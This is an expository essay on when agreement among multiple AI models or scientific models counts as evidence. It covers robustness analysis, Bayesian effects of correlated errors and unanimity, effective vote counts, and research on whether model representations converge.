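Scientists often rely on models that they know are partly false. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins argued that scientists can still learn from such models if several with different simplifications give the same result, because that result probably does not depend on any one simplification. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher William Wimsatt developed this idea, known as robustness analysis, and extended it to measurements and experiments.

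Critics object that comparing models adds no new observations. According to *Robustness Analysis*, which defends a revised version of the practice, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober regard it as a non-empirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. If all the models share a false assumption, a result that depends on it will appear in all of them.

Climate science faces this problem because research groups around the world run many models and often report where they agree. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker asked whether agreement on an interesting prediction about future climate shows that the prediction is likely to be true, whether it should significantly increase confidence in the prediction, and whether it makes the claim to have evidence for it more secure. For the models of the time, she found that none of these conclusions followed from the arguments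 she considered. Her doubts about what agreement adds do not affect the evidence for global warming from physics and observation. Dethier also faults the reliance on agreement, and expects that scientists can learn more from the same models by using them in other ways.

One reason for doubt is that climate models have common ancestors. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) recovered much of this ancestry from the models' outputs alone, by grouping models with similar simulated patterns of temperature or rainfall. The groups brought together many models from the same institution, models with versions of the same atmospheric component, and successive versions of a single model.

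Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) traced the ancestry of climate models' code in *Climate Model Code Genealogy*. Their family tree covers 167 models, according to a summary in *Eos*, and follows the code for atmospheric physics, because the treatment of clouds causes much of the uncertainty about future warming. They found 12 main families, whose members often had similar climate properties. An average that counts every model equally therefore gives extra weight to large families. Kuma and colleagues proposed weights to correct for this, which reduced a difference between two generations of models in how much the climate warms in response to carbon dioxide. This suggests that part of the difference came from the mix of families.

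A similar family tree for language models would have to rely more on outputs, because developers rarely disclose enough about how they train their models. Tieman and Markou's comparison of writing resembles Masson and Knutti's method.

### Ruling out a rival explanation

Knowing how two sources are related doesn't settle how different they need to be for their agreement to count as evidence. Schupbach argues in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that the usual answers, which all draw on probabilistic independence, miss the kind of difference that matters. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), he proposes instead that another agreeing source is useful if it could have ruled out a rival explanation of the earlier agreement. The new source should be likely to give the same result if the favoured hypothesis is true, and a different result if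 the rival is true.

For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water, a movement now called Brownian motion. Repeating the observation with pollen from a hundred more plants would not have ruled out that the particles moved because they came from something living. He instead tried powdered glass and rock, which should have stayed still if life caused the motion, but they jiggled too.

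Under Schupbach's criterion, a very similar source can be more useful than a very different one. Suppose again that five models choose option B on an exam question, and the suspected reason is a bias toward the letter B. Moving that answer to option D and asking one of the five models again is a good test, even though both responses come from the same weights. If the suspected reason is instead that all five learned the answer from one mistaken website, shuffling the options is useless, and so is asking a sixth developer's model whose training text included the same website.

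In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) argues that Schupbach's account has limits when the sources are models rather than experiments. With language models, it can be hard in practice to work out what a new model would have answered if the rival explanation were true. Brown knew that glass had never been alive, but outsiders seldom know whether a sixth model's training text contained the mistaken website.

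## How much agreement should raise confidence

Schupbach's test for a further source is whether it would probably have answered differently if a rival explanation were true. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns that comparison into a number. It is simplest in terms of odds, where 3 to 1 means a probability of 75 per cent:

odds after the agreement = odds before × P(agreement | answer true) / P(agreement | answer false)

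The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If agreement is almost as probable when the answer is false as when it is true, the ratio is close to 1, and the agreement should barely raise confidence in the answer, however many models take part.

Letting models debate can make them agree much more often without making them much more accurate. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes a panel that first judged a set of items separately and then debated them for three rounds. The share of unanimous verdicts rose by 60 percentage points, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 per cent. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 items, and on 16 of these a split vote gave some warning. Afterwards it was wrong on 22 items, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous.

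### Five independent models

In the exam question, all five models chose option B. Suppose that each model answers 70 per cent of such questions correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, so that it chooses each wrong option 10 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the four options seemed equally likely beforehand, so the odds on B were 1 to 3.

A model chooses B 70 per cent of the time if B is correct and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't, so each independent vote for B multiplies the odds by seven. One vote brings them to 7 to 3, a probability of 70 per cent, which is the model's accuracy. Five votes multiply the odds by 7⁵, bringing them to 16,807 to 3, a probability of 99.98 per cent that B is correct.

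With only two options, the same five votes are weaker evidence because all the mistakes fall on one answer, and B would be correct with probability 98.6 per cent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the general rule for two options. If each model is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the ratio of unanimously wrong panels to unanimously right ones is (q/p)ⁿ for n models, which shrinks exponentially as the panel grows. The paper adds that correlated errors can make unanimously wrong panels much more common, and that these panels look the same to a user as unanimously right ones.

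### When some questions mislead every model

Now suppose that on 5 per cent of questions, all five models always give the same wrong answer, and on the other 95 per cent they behave as before. Out of 10,000 questions, they are unanimous and wrong on the 500 in the first group. On the remaining 9,500, they are unanimous and right about 1,597 times and unanimous and wrong less than once. A unanimous answer is therefore right about 1,597 times in 2,097, or 76 per cent of the time.

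With ten models, the 500 unanimous errors remain, but all ten are right on only about 268 questions, so a unanimous answer is right 35 per cent of the time.

| Models, all agreeing | Right if independent | Right if 5% of questions mislead every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 76.1% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 34.9% |
| 12 | over 99.99% | 20.8% |

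If the shared mistake is equally likely to fall on any wrong option, five votes for B now multiply its odds by about 9.6 instead of 16,807. A single vote multiplies them by about 6, so the other four add little.

The misleading questions also lower each model's overall accuracy to 66.5 per cent. If the models did well enough on the other questions to bring this up to 70 per cent, a unanimous answer would be right 80 per cent of the time with five models and 47 per cent with ten. The assumption that 5 per cent of questions are misleading matters more. If only half a per cent were, a unanimous answer would be right 97 per cent of the time with five models and 85 per cent with ten.

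### Unanimity as a warning sign

In the last column of the table, confidence peaks at three models and then falls. A unanimous answer from ten models is less likely to be right than one model's answer. With twelve models, the probability that B is right drops below the 25 per cent it had before any model answered, so at that point unanimity is evidence against B.

This happens because, once five models have chosen B, a sixth is more likely to choose it if B is wrong than if B is right. If B is right, the sixth model will choose it 70 per cent of the time. If B is wrong, the question is almost certainly a misleading one, and the sixth model is sure to choose B as well.

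Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in police line-ups. They assumed, based on earlier experiments, that a witness picks out the suspect 52 per cent of the time if he is guilty and about 13 per cent of the time if he is innocent. They also assumed that 1 per cent of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that witnesses at a biased line-up pick him 90 per cent of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks below 95 per cent, with three unanimous witnesses. As more witnesses agree, it falls back towards 50 per cent, because a long run of identifications suggests that the line-up was biased and the identifications are therefore not evidence of guilt. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

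Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if its judges condemned him unanimously. They acknowledge that judges who discuss a case do not reach independent verdicts, so the calculation for the court is only a rough guide.

The reversal depends on three assumptions, one of which is that a hidden failure affects all the sources at once and makes them agree more reliably than the truth does. For example, a biased line-up produces an identification 90 per cent of the time, while a fair line-up with a guilty suspect produces one 52 per cent of the time.

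Another assumption is that the answer produced by the failure gives no information about the truth. Gunn and colleagues drop this assumption in an example about laboratory tests of where a Roman pot was made. If the tests can still distinguish slightly between possible origins after they have failed, confidence falls for a while as more results agree, then rises back towards certainty. In the example with the five models, confidence falls towards zero, further than in either of their examples, because the shared answer is always wrong.

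The third assumption is that unanimity on the right answer becomes rare as the panel grows. That is true if every model has a separate 30 per cent chance of missing every ordinary question, but real tests contain many questions that all good models get right. Suppose that 5 per cent of questions still mislead every model, that half of the others are so easy that no model misses them, and that each model gets the rest right 40 per cent of the time. The models' average accuracy is the same as before, but a unanimous answer is right about 90 per cent of the time with either five or ten models. The misleading questions still limit how much confidence unanimity can justify, but that confidence does not fall noticeably as the panel grows.

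Under these assumptions, a dissenting vote can also, oddly, raise confidence in the majority answer. If five models choose B and a sixth chooses something else, the question cannot be one that misleads every model, so the probability that B is right rises to 99.95 per cent. This figure is unreliable in practice because a real misconception will often mislead five models out of six.

When questions are hard, even a unanimous answer can also be more likely wrong than right. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. On the hardest set, all eight agreed on 29 per cent of the questions, and 79 per cent of those unanimous answers were wrong. That alone doesn't show that unanimity made an answer less likely to be right, because answers chosen by a split vote may have been wrong even more often.

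### The effective number of votes

Researchers often describe a panel with correlated errors by saying how many independent votes it is worth. If n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between the errors of two models, then

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten models with an error correlation r of 0.4 count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 2.2 independent votes. Each additional model helps less, because the effective number of votes can never exceed 1/r, which is 2.5 here.

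The formula comes from survey statistics. Each model scores 1 on a question if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If each score has variance v and each pair of scores has correlation r, the average of n models' scores has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which is the sum of n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of rv, divided by n². For independent models, the variance would be v/n. The effective number is the size of the independent panel whose average would have the same variance as the real panel's. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the same derivation for repeated samples from one model.

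The correlation should be measured between errors, because accurate models' answers correlate anyway, as competent jurors' votes do. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore measures the correlation between its models' judgments separately for correct and incorrect responses. When it pooled all the responses, one pair of reasoning models appeared much more correlated than the other pairs, but the difference disappeared when it separated the correct responses from the incorrect ones.

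Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 votes. They agreed unanimously on 319 items and were right on 90.9 per cent of those, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right on more than 99.9 per cent of the items they agreed on. All nine were wrong on 51 items. By subtraction, they gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22.

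Panels with the same effective number can differ widely in how likely their unanimous answers are to be right, so putting that number into Bayes' rule as if it were a count of independent votes does not reliably give this probability. For Kohli's panel, the calculation gives about 92 per cent, close to the observed 90.9.

Consider two panels of ten models each that answer yes-or-no questions. In both panels, each model is right 70 per cent of the time and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.4. Treating each panel as 2.2 independent votes would therefore imply that a unanimous answer is right 86 per cent of the time.

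- In one panel, all the models copy a single answer on 40 per cent of questions and judge independently on the rest. Nearly all the unanimous answers are copied, so they are right only 71 per cent of the time.
- In the other, the models never copy, and their errors correlate only because some questions are harder than others. If difficulty follows the distribution that Liu uses below, unanimous answers are right 89 per cent of the time.

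If the second panel instead answered four-option questions and spread its mistakes evenly across the three wrong options, its unanimous answers would be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Its effective number would still be 2.2, because error correlation does not measure whether the wrong answers match.

The copying panel comes from *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), which uses it to show that the effective number does not limit the accuracy of a majority either. With enough models, the majority would be right on nearly all the questions that the models judge independently and on 70 per cent of the copied ones, or 88 per cent overall. The panel's effective number can never exceed 2.5, yet a majority of five fully independent models would be right only 83.7 per cent of the time.

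The effective number also leaves out how accurate the models are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4 votes, but their majority was right 93.3 per cent of the time. Adding three Gemini models and five weaker open models raised the panel's effective number to 3.8 votes but lowered its accuracy to 91.5 per cent.

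The formula is useful for its original purpose of judging how precise an average is. Someone who compares two AI systems by averaging ten judges' votes will overestimate the precision of the result if they count every vote as separate evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that up to 28 per cent of its comparisons showed a statistically significant difference when it treated the votes as independent, but not when it allowed for the correlation between them.

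### The shared-error floor

How much to trust unanimity depends on how often all the models give the same wrong answer, a rate called the shared-error floor. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) derives this rate from the models' average accuracy a, their error correlation r, and the pull s of the shared wrong answer, which is the probability that a model gives that answer when it is wrong.

Liu assumes that each question has its own probability p that a model will get it right, and that once p is fixed, the models succeed or fail independently. The value of p varies between questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The distribution has mean a, and a second parameter, k, controls its spread. As with Eckhardt and Lee's programs, differences in difficulty alone make the errors coincide. The variance of p is a(1 − a)/(k + 1), and dividing it by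 a(1 − a), the variance of one model's errors, gives the error correlation. So r = 1/(k + 1), or

k = 1/r − 1

Averaging (1 − p)ⁿ over the distribution gives the share of questions that all n models get wrong. It is a product of n factors, one for each value of j from 0 to n − 1:

P(all wrong) = product of ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j)

Each factor is the probability that the next model is wrong, given that all the earlier ones were. For three models with accuracy 0.7 and correlation 0.5, k is 1 and the factors are 0.3/1, 1.3/2 and 2.3/3. The first model is wrong 30 per cent of the time. When it is wrong, the question is more likely to be hard, so the second model is wrong 65 per cent of the time. When both are wrong, the third is wrong 77 per cent of the time. All three are wrong on about 15 per cent of questions, compared with 2.7 per cent if their errors were uncorrelated.

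For the panel to be unanimous, each of the wrong answers must also be the shared one, which has probability sⁿ:

shared-error floor = sⁿ × P(all wrong)

If the pull is 0.6, s³ is 0.216 and the floor is about 3.2 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent when errors are uncorrelated. Correlation also raises the share of questions that all three models get right from 34 to 54 per cent. Unanimous answers are therefore more common, but they are right 94 per cent of the time instead of 98.

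A pull of 0.6 may be low for multiple-choice tests. The error agreement that Kim and colleagues found on four-option questions fits a pull of about 0.75, which would raise the floor for these three models to 6.3 per cent.

Under Liu's formula, larger panels are more trustworthy, the opposite of what happens in Gunn and colleagues' line-ups. With the original figures, a unanimous answer is right 98 per cent of the time from five models and 99.9 per cent of the time from ten. Whenever average accuracy is at least one half, each additional model that agrees makes the unanimous answer more likely to be right. This is because some questions are always easy enough for the whole panel to answer correctly, while each additional model that errs has a 40 per cent chance of giving a different wrong answer, which breaks the agreement.

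That second reason assumes that the pull is the same for every question. Suppose that on 60 per cent of questions all the models that err give the same wrong answer, and that on the rest wrong answers never match. The average pull is still 0.6, but the floor is 9 per cent for three models and 4 per cent for ten. For ten models, the formula with a constant pull gives 0.04 per cent. A unanimous answer from ten models would be right about 91 per cent of the time. The pull probably varies a great deal, since Bradley's models gave scattered answers on some questions and converged on one wrong answer on others.

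Liu refines the formula differently for questions with several popular wrong answers. If erring models choose these answers with probabilities s₁, s₂ and so on, the sum s₁ⁿ + s₂ⁿ + … replaces sⁿ. With two such answers, each chosen with probability 0.3, the floor for three models is only 0.8 per cent. In Liu's experiments, this version came within about one percentage point of the observed floor on average, but its inputs have to come from questions with known answers.

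### Questions with many possible answers

Accidental matches are much rarer when a question is open-ended. Suppose that two independent models are each right 70 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. If they give the same answer to a four-option question, it has a 94.2 per cent chance of being right. If the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, the chance is 99.98 per cent. Reaching that level on the four-option question would take five matching answers.

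The number of possible answers matters even more when the models are weak. If two models are each right 30 per cent of the time, an answer they agree on is right 36 per cent of the time when there are four options, and over 99 per cent of the time when there are a thousand possible numbers.

Ding found some evidence of this advantage in repeated samples from single models. He tested them on four-option science questions and on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Agreement among 50 samples predicted correctness better on AIME in all six of his comparisons, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.59, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 on the science questions. The two tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the number of possible answers may explain only part of the gap.

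Real mistakes, however, are not spread evenly. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) work out how much this matters for a model that answers the same question many times. Let L measure how widely the wrong answers are spread, so that the most common wrong answer makes up at most 1/L of them. No wrong answer can then make up more than 1/L of all the answers. If L is 3, an answer that the model gives more than a third of the time in the long run must be right. If L is 1, all the mistakes may be the same, so no level of agreement guarantees that the answer is right.

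One study tested three chart-reading models, redrawing each chart in eight styles without changing the data. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median value of L, which measures the spread of errors, was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. Agreement would have to exceed 67 to 75 per cent to rule out an error with that much spread. Half of these questions had errors that were at least as concentrated.

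A shared wrong answer removes most of the advantage of open-ended questions. Suppose that 5 per cent of questions again mislead every model, but each question now has a thousand possible answers. A unanimous answer from five models is still right only 76 per cent of the time, because nearly all the unanimous errors come from the misleading questions rather than from accidental matches. One of Liu's examples is a physics problem about how many times a particle goes round an accelerator. Four models from different developers all answered 2,500, but the answer key gives 3,536. Separate arithmetic slips are very unlikely to have produced the same number, and Liu attributes the error to an assumption that all four models made in setting up the problem.

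## The argument that a shared world makes models converge

In the accelerator problem, the models agreed because they shared a mistake. Some researchers argue that, as models improve, the world they share increasingly leads them to agree by moving them towards one accurate way of encoding it. If so, agreement between good models depends at least partly on what is true.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument of this kind. It proposes that neural networks are converging on a single representation, a statistical model of reality, even when their training objectives, data and kinds of input differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, training data are the shadows and the real world casts them.

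The hypothesis is that all good models represent the world in the same way and that this shared representation reflects reality. Earlier researchers called the first part the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. Convergence alone would not establish the second part, because models could also converge on a representation shaped by the habits of people who write for the web.

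Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Models that did well on a range of visual tasks had similar representations, while weak models' representations varied more. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. Some of these vision models were trained on pictures alone, so they could not have learned their arrangement from the documents the language models were trained on.

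### Three reasons to expect convergence

The argument's first premise is that the more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations are adequate for all of them. A model that only has to tell cats from dogs can rely on the shape of the ears, but ear shape won't help it judge distances or recognize a street. Learning to predict text amounts to learning many tasks at once, because the next word may depend on chemistry in one document and on a court's reasoning in another.

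Narrowing the set of adequate representations may still leave more than one. As Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle*, a network can stretch its representation in some directions and undo the stretch in its final layer. Its outputs stay the same on every input, so no amount of data for the task can rule out the stretched version.

The second premise is that larger models can reach representations that smaller ones can't. If there is a best representation, two small models may each learn a different approximation to it, while two large ones both come close. This assumes that one representation is best, or nearly best, for all the objectives involved.

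The third premise is that training favours simple solutions. A very large model could fit its data in many complicated ways, but Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend towards simple fits and that this tendency strengthens with size. Developers also often encourage simplicity deliberately by adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Shi and colleagues tested this penalty in a very simple case, training pairs of small linear networks to reproduce their inputs. Without the penalty, none of the pairs ended up with matching distances between items, however much data they used. With it, the pairs matched reliably once each network had about 4,000 examples.

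Huh and colleagues suggest that a preference for simplicity leads models towards reality if the laws of nature are simple. But errors can be simple too. In the earlier experiments with contradictory documents, models mostly did not prefer the truth when the errors followed one coherent rule.

### What an idealized learner recovers

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical example of convergence. They imagine a world made up of a sequence of separate events, each of which can produce an observation of any kind, such as a picture or a sentence. A learner receives pairs of observations and has to distinguish pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. It gives each observation a vector and measures how strongly two observations go together by the inner product of their vectors, which is large when the vectors are long and point the same way.

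The best such learner makes the inner product equal, up to a constant, to the pointwise mutual information of the two observations:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b close together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose thunder and lightning each make up 1 per cent of observations. If they were unrelated, a pair of nearby observations would be lightning followed by thunder 0.01 per cent of the time. If the true figure is 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 50 and the PMI is about 3.9.

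In this imaginary world, each event produces one picture and one sentence, and no two events share a picture or a sentence. Any two pictures therefore occur together exactly as often as the corresponding sentences. A learner trained only on pictures and one trained only on sentences will find the same PMI for every pair of events, so both will place the events at the same distances from one another.

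Huh and colleagues tested this idea with colours. They worked out one arrangement of colours from which ones appear together in photographs, and took others from language models trained on text. The arrangements were roughly the same and resembled how people perceive colours.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" concedes that its proof strictly holds only when observations are one-to-one. Real pictures and sentences carry different information. Words can't fully convey a total solar eclipse, and a picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech". The paper therefore suggests a weaker version, in which the information shared by two kinds of input limits how closely their representations can match. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought language models' representations closer to those of vision models.

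Robotics had not shown the same convergence, and a system built for one narrow purpose may do better with a shortcut that has little to do with reality. Researchers' shared preferences could also make models converge, because many researchers try to build systems that reason like people and favour designs that run well on the available hardware. Similarity that arises this way reflects those preferences rather than the world, even if the models work well.

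The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth put forward in the early 2020s, is the related claim that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same concepts, including many that people already use. It rests on the observation that a few summary quantities often carry nearly all the information about a system that matters at a distance. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas predict its effect on a distant object about as well as the positions of all its molecules would. Even if the hypothesis is true, models that share a concept, such as melting point, can still disagree about facts, such as the melting point of gold.

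### Two measures of alignment

Researchers can't compare two models' vectors number by number, because the models may use different numbers of dimensions and assign them different roles. They instead give both models the same items and compare how each model arranges them. Suppose that two very simple models encode each of six words as a single number:

| | Dog | Wolf | Teapot | Kettle | Oak | Pine |
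|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap takes the k nearest neighbours of each item in each model and measures how many are the same:

overlap = average over all items of (neighbours in common / k)

With k = 1, the overlap here is 1, the highest possible score, because each word has the same nearest neighbour in both models.

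Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole arrangement. For each model, one subtracts the average vector from every item's vector, then makes a table of the inner products of all pairs of items, including each item with itself. If K and L are corresponding entries in the two models' tables, then

CKA = sum of (K × L) / √(sum of K² × sum of L²)

When each vector is a single number, this equals the squared correlation between the two models' numbers, which is 0.25 for the six words. The score is low because model A puts the kitchenware between the animals and the trees, while model B puts the trees in the middle.

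Huh and colleagues compared pictures and captions using neighbour overlap, with k = 10 and 1,024 pairs. The highest score was only 0.16. They left open whether this was strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

### Correcting for width and depth

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. One reason is their width, the number of dimensions in their vectors. When there are many dimensions and few items, the items' vectors can all be nearly at right angles to one another. A model's table of inner products then has large entries only where an item is paired with itself, so two unrelated models have similar tables and a high CKA score.

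Model width does little to distort neighbour overlap. Two unrelated models share on average k/(n − 1) of their neighbours, however wide they are, where k is the number of neighbours counted for each item and n is the number of items. For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, that is about 1 per cent.

Depth also inflates scores. Every layer of a network has its own representation, and researchers often compare all the layers of one model with all the layers of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 30-layer models this way involves 900 comparisons, so a lucky match is more likely than with two ten-layer models.

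Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that the pictures and captions no longer correspond, and repeating the entire comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they take the score that only about 5 per cent of shuffles exceed as a threshold:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A score below the threshold counts as 0. If the raw score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the calibrated score is about 0.17.

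They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. Before calibration, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability. Calibration reduced the correlation to 0.45, and other global measures showed a similar drop. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85, although the distances to the neighbours differed between models.

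Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one. Two models with the same global arrangement must also agree on each item's neighbours, but models can agree on neighbours and still arrange the items quite differently, as the six words show.

### Coarse and fine agreement

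The evidence from neighbours is weak when there are few items to choose from. A picture of a sports car may have a picture of a lorry as its nearest neighbour because the set contains nothing closer, and the same may be true of the captions. With millions of candidates, a vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car, so the choices wouldn't match even though both are reasonable.

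Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by looking for the neighbours of the original 1,024 items among many more candidates. The overlap between a vision model's and a language model's 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. The 15 million came from a different collection, which may explain part of the drop, but the overlap also fell sharply with a million candidates from the original collection. Even 0.008 is thousands of times what unrelated models would score, so the two models still have something in common.

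Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62, even with the larger sets. The overlap between vision and language models also held steady when k was always 1 per cent of the number of candidates. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

Short captions might explain the difference, since "a red car" doesn't mention the angle of the photograph. Koepke and colleagues therefore made captions of up to 500 words for photographs of a thousand kinds of object. Longer captions improved alignment only up to about 100 to 250 words. Alignment between vision and language models reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the level between vision models on a measure that ranks the distances between all pairs of items and correlates the two rankings. It reached 83 to 92 per cent on CKA, which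 gives more weight to broad differences.

Among newer language models, those that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge were no longer more closely aligned with vision models. The original trend partly continued when the researchers measured ability by text prediction or commonsense completion.

These results leave it uncertain why a panel of language models agrees. Language models match one another closely, but they also share much of their training text. Shared text is less likely to explain a match between a language model and a vision model, but that match is coarse. It may also partly reflect what people choose to photograph and write about, so experiments that vary the training data are a more direct test of the cause.

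### Related items and their distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defended a form of global convergence. It noted that CKA, unlike neighbour overlap, covers the whole arrangement and depends on actual distances. Calibration might have weakened the CKA trend because distances differ between models, even if the models agree globally about which items are related.

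They therefore devised a global measure that ignores distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. Model A's tree for the six words has five links: dog to wolf, wolf to teapot, teapot to kettle, kettle to oak and oak to pine. Model B's tree shares three of these links (dog to wolf, teapot to kettle and oak to pine), so the tree overlap is 0.6.

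After calibration, tree overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs of vision and language models and generally grew with model size. You and colleagues then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the two models. When a 10 per cent difference in length reduced a link's weight to 39 per cent, the average tree score fell to 35 per cent of its earlier level. Stricter rules also flattened the growth with model size. They concluded that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

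### How much depends on the protocol

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that these studies disagree partly because they test for different degrees of similarity. In the idealized result, the learners agree on the distance between every pair of items, whereas neighbour overlap requires only that they place some of the same items close together. Shi and colleagues re-examined each study's measurements with this difference in mind.

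Comparing spanning trees turned out to reveal little more about global structure than measuring neighbour overlap does. The tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and all three shared links in the six-word example are of this kind. For real vision and language models, about 88 per cent of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The other links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these matches increase with model size.

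Shi and colleagues attribute part of the fall in agreement in Koepke and colleagues' experiment to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours among millions of candidates are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. Koepke and colleagues had made much the same point, so the two papers disagree more about what to call the measurement than about the measurement itself. Shi and colleagues' own figures also show detailed agreement falling with scale. As they increased the number of pictures from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points barely changed.

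Their most important objection is to the calibration of CKA. The expected CKA of two unrelated layers is roughly their effective number of dimensions divided by n − 1, where n is the number of items. If two unrelated layers each spread 1,024 items evenly over 300 dimensions, they will score about 0.29 by chance. When researchers calibrate the best match among all layers, the layers with the highest chance score set the threshold, and these may not be the layers that match best. If that chance score grows faster with model size than the best match does, calibration can remove or reverse the rise in similarity with model size.

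The table shows how this affected four families of language models. Each figure is an average rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models, using the best-matching layers.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| Llama 1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead chose the middle or last layers in advance, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

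Their results only weakly support convergence itself. The Llama 1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. How the data are prepared can also matter as much as the calibration. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, neighbour overlap increased with model size (a correlation of 0.84) when Shi and colleagues first limited extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without that step, the correlation was −0.92. The growth of neighbour overlap had survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration, but at least in this family it depends on this technical choice.

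### From shared representations to true answers

Even if all models did converge on one global arrangement, their answers could still be false. The proof of convergence assumes that each sentence stands for exactly one event, so its imaginary world has no errors, lies or fiction. In real text, people can write a sentence whether or not the event it describes happened.

The statistics that the idealized learner recovers describe the text it learns from. "Great Wall" and "Moon" occur together both in the old claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and in corrections of it, so both raise the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI). Language models learn much more than pairwise statistics and can tell an assertion from a denial, but what they learn from predicting text is still when writers assert or deny something.

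Huh and colleagues set a similar condition when they predict that larger models will make fewer false statements. The training data must be a sufficiently complete and varied record of the world. They expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, rather than remove them.

An answer also depends on what a model does with its representation. Two models with the same representation can still give different answers, and one of them may be wrong. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for such cases among 14 language models from eight families. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and measured how similar the models' representations were (using CKA) at the last token of each question.

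The models' representations were more alike on problems they tended to get wrong. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Mathematics showed the opposite pattern, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, but they offer this explanation only after seeing the results.

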